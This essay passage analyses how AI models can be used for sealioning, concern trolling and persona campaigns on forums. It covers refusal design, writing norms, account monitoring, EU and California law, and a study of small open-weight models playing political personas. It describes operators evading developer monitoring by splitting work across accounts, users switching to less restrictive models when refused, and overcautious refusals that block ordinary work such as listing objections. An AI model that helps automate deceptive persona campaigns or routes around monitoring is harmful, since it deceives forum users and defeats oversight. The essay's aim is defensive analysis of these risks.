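A request for one more polite question about accident figures could come from a student, a reporter or a councillor rehearsing for a public meeting. Debate coaches need examples of sealioning to teach people to spot it. A novelist may need dialogue for a tiresome neighbour, and someone who supports the cycle lane may want a devil's advocate to test the case for it. They all need the same text as the man. The harm comes when he sends it to someone who has already answered.

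The man's prompt may not include her answers. If he asks for ten sceptical questions at the start of the evening, the model writes them before she has said anything. To prevent this, a developer would have to make its model refuse to list objections to a claim, and listing objections is among the more useful things people ask chatbots to do.

Refusing to help someone repeat a question could also help the wrong side. A resident who has asked a councillor three times why the lane stops short of the school, without getting a straight answer, might want a chatbot's help asking again. A model trained to avoid repeated questions would refuse her, which would make it easier for the councillor to keep dodging the question.

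With other tactics, the request reveals more of the deception. A concern troll pretends to support the side they criticize, so someone like Tad Furtado would have to tell the model to write as a disappointed Democrat. Someone who wants a deflection has to ask, in some form, for a reply that avoids the point. A user who wants a Gish gallop can just ask for every argument against the lane, though the model could at least say which arguments are weak. A model has the most grounds to refuse when the user must describe the deception to get the text, which a sealion doesn't have to do.

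An operator who automates personas to keep residents busy for weeks cannot foresee every thread, so they have to write general instructions about whom to approach and when to stop. Those instructions may reveal the aim even if none of the resulting questions does. A developer would therefore do better to test whether its models accept such instructions than whether they will write a single question. A careful operator could still hide the aim by using ordinary software to choose the targets and asking the model only for courteous questions.

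### Norms for how a model writes

A developer could also train a model to help with an argument while keeping to certain standards. This would hinder sincere users less than a refusal would.

One norm models could follow is not to invent personal testimony for someone to post as real, as they often did in the r/changemyview experiment. The deception is in the text itself, so the model does not have to guess what the user will do later. A model can still help a woman who really was a surrogate mother write about her experience, using the facts she supplies. If a user asks for a story and supplies no facts, the model can leave gaps for them to fill in.

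The rule needs an exception for fiction, which some people will abuse by claiming to be novelists. Others will make up the facts themselves and have the model polish them. But a liar would still have to invent 30 consistent life stories instead of asking the model for them in one sentence. This would hinder false consensus and concern trolling more than sealioning, since the man on the town forum hardly mentions himself.

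Disclosure of AI authorship is harder to build into a model. A program that posts by itself can carry a label, but a person who copies text out of a chatbot can delete any notice the model adds, just as they can delete the name of a fallacy. The duty to disclose then falls on the person, and honest people such as the Polish-speaking resident will bear most of it. A fairer rule would ask people to disclose when a model supplied the argument, but not when it only helped with grammar.

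Disclosure also has no bearing on whether a bot argues in good faith, since a labelled bot can still ask for the accident figures seven times. But a label can prevent false consensus, because few readers would mistake 30 declared bots for 30 neighbours.

The norm that best fits sealioning is to concede points the other person has already answered. Suppose the man pastes in the resident's reply and asks the model to write another request for evidence. The model could point out that she has already given the figures and offer a question that builds on them, such as one about junctions without a cycle lane. A sincere sceptic would get a better question than the one he asked for. Even if the man is arguing in bad faith, using the question would move the discussion forward, and he would have to ignore the model's advice if he wanted to keep asking for the same evidence.

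This has the model apply the test of whether the next question depends on the last answer. The test would need exceptions, since a lawyer may repeat a question to an evasive witness and a devil's advocate is supposed to be stubborn. The model would also have to tell an answer from a dodge, which people find difficult on disputed matters. It could not apply the test if the man left her reply out of his request, but an automated persona that reads the whole thread would have the reply.

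No published test seems to measure this behaviour, but one would be easy to run. Researchers could give models forum threads, half with a full answer and half with an evasive one, and have them write the next question. They would count how often the model asked for something the thread had already answered. A good model would concede the point after a full answer and keep asking after an evasive one. Kanke's eight truth-defending responses suggest that models can at least treat a settled claim as a reason to object.

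### Watching accounts instead of requests

A developer can see how often an account has asked for the same thing, which a model answering one request may not be able to see. Seven polite questions are unremarkable, but a thousand in one day to the same few residents would stand out. OpenAI says that it monitors use, with privacy safeguards, and lets people appeal enforcement decisions. Its threat reports show that it has closed accounts.

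Monitoring would probably miss the man, because his seven requests would fall below any sensible threshold. That may be acceptable, because he can do only limited damage alone. Monitoring is most likely to catch an operator running many personas, which is the case that language models change the most.

Examining users' conversations also has drawbacks. Some of the conversations a developer would have to read are people's private attempts to work out their politics. A teacher preparing exercises on fallacies could produce a log that looks alarming, as could a company that uses the model to moderate forums. Labelled compliance would help little here, since teachers' requests attract the most labels. An operator can also split the work among several accounts or companies, leaving only a modest number of polite questions in each log.

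A forum can see what someone posted but not where the text came from. If it suspected a group of accounts, it could send their comments to model developers, who usually don't know where their models' output is posted but could check whether their models had written the comments. That would be better evidence than an AI detector's score. But people could also use these checks to find out whether a neighbour uses a chatbot, so a developer ought to answer only questions about large groups of accounts, and to enforce its own policies without naming anyone.

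### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. An evening lost to a bad-faith argument almost certainly wouldn't count as significant harm, but a campaign that drove a journalist out of her profession might.

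The EU AI Act's disclosure duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. A company that provides a system meant to talk directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover these duties or the ban on manipulation.

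Little of this applies to the man on the town forum. The Act's duties for users of AI exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. He also pastes in the text himself, so the residents are dealing with a person, at least formally. An agency that ran 30 automated personas for a client would have a much weaker case for exemption, since its system would be interacting directly with people who did not know it was an AI.

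California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. It would cover an argument about a cycle lane only if the lane were on the ballot. Even then, it probably wouldn't cover text that a person pasted in from a model.

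These laws target undisclosed bots, but people can exhaust others in a debate without using one. A law against sealioning would have to define when a citizen has asked a question too often, and officials would be the first to use it. Legislators seem right to have left this to forums.

### Models that anyone can run

All these norms depend on a developer that wants to enforce them. Nobody monitors requests to an open-weight model running on a user's own computer, and users can retrain it to remove behaviors they dislike.

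Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested how well small models serve this purpose. He ran three open-weight models and Gemini Nano, which Google supplies with its Chrome browser, on ordinary hardware. Each model played eight political personas, from far left to far right, in response to 180 threads from r/changemyview. In half of the 11,520 outputs, the persona replied to the original post, and in the other half to a comment that had changed the poster's mind. Olejnik recorded no refusals.

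The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model. Personas also became more extreme when replying to a counter-argument. For the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies judged extreme rose from 42–64 per cent, depending on the model, to 69–85 per cent. When the judge could see the thread, it found the sarcastic and condescending personas less true to character and the moderate, empathetic one more so. This suggests that models could sustain sealioning, which requires staying pleasant under provocation.

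The absence of refusals is not very striking, because Olejnik asked for political opinions in character. Large hosted models might also have written these, but he did not test any for comparison. One of the four models that wrote the replies also judged them, and no people rated them. Olejnik did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone or drew an answer. The small models were also poor at controlling length, which would matter on a forum. When replying to the original post, they came within a fifth of the requested length in at most a quarter of cases.

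Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting and disrupting campaigns. This is persuasive when a campaign is well organised, because its operators can make up for much of a small model's weakness by posting only its best drafts.

Most users are not well-organised operations, though, and small obstacles may put them off. Suppose it takes an hour to install a local model and get it writing usable questions. The man's seven questions took him 14 minutes to type, so installing the model would take longer than typing them himself. At the same typing speed, an operator who wants 1,000 questions would save more than 30 hours by installing it. Refusals and monitoring by hosted services would then barely slow the operator, but would leave the casual user to type his own questions, as sealions did in 2014.

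Even covert operators with ample resources have kept using ChatGPT despite the risk of exposure. Because hosted models are convenient, their developers have more influence than the existence of open-weight models would suggest.

The table of refusal rates weakens the argument from friction. DeepSeek and Grok refused almost nothing, and the man can open either in a browser. If GPT or Claude refuses his request, he can paste it into DeepSeek or Grok without installing anything, which takes less time than typing the question himself.
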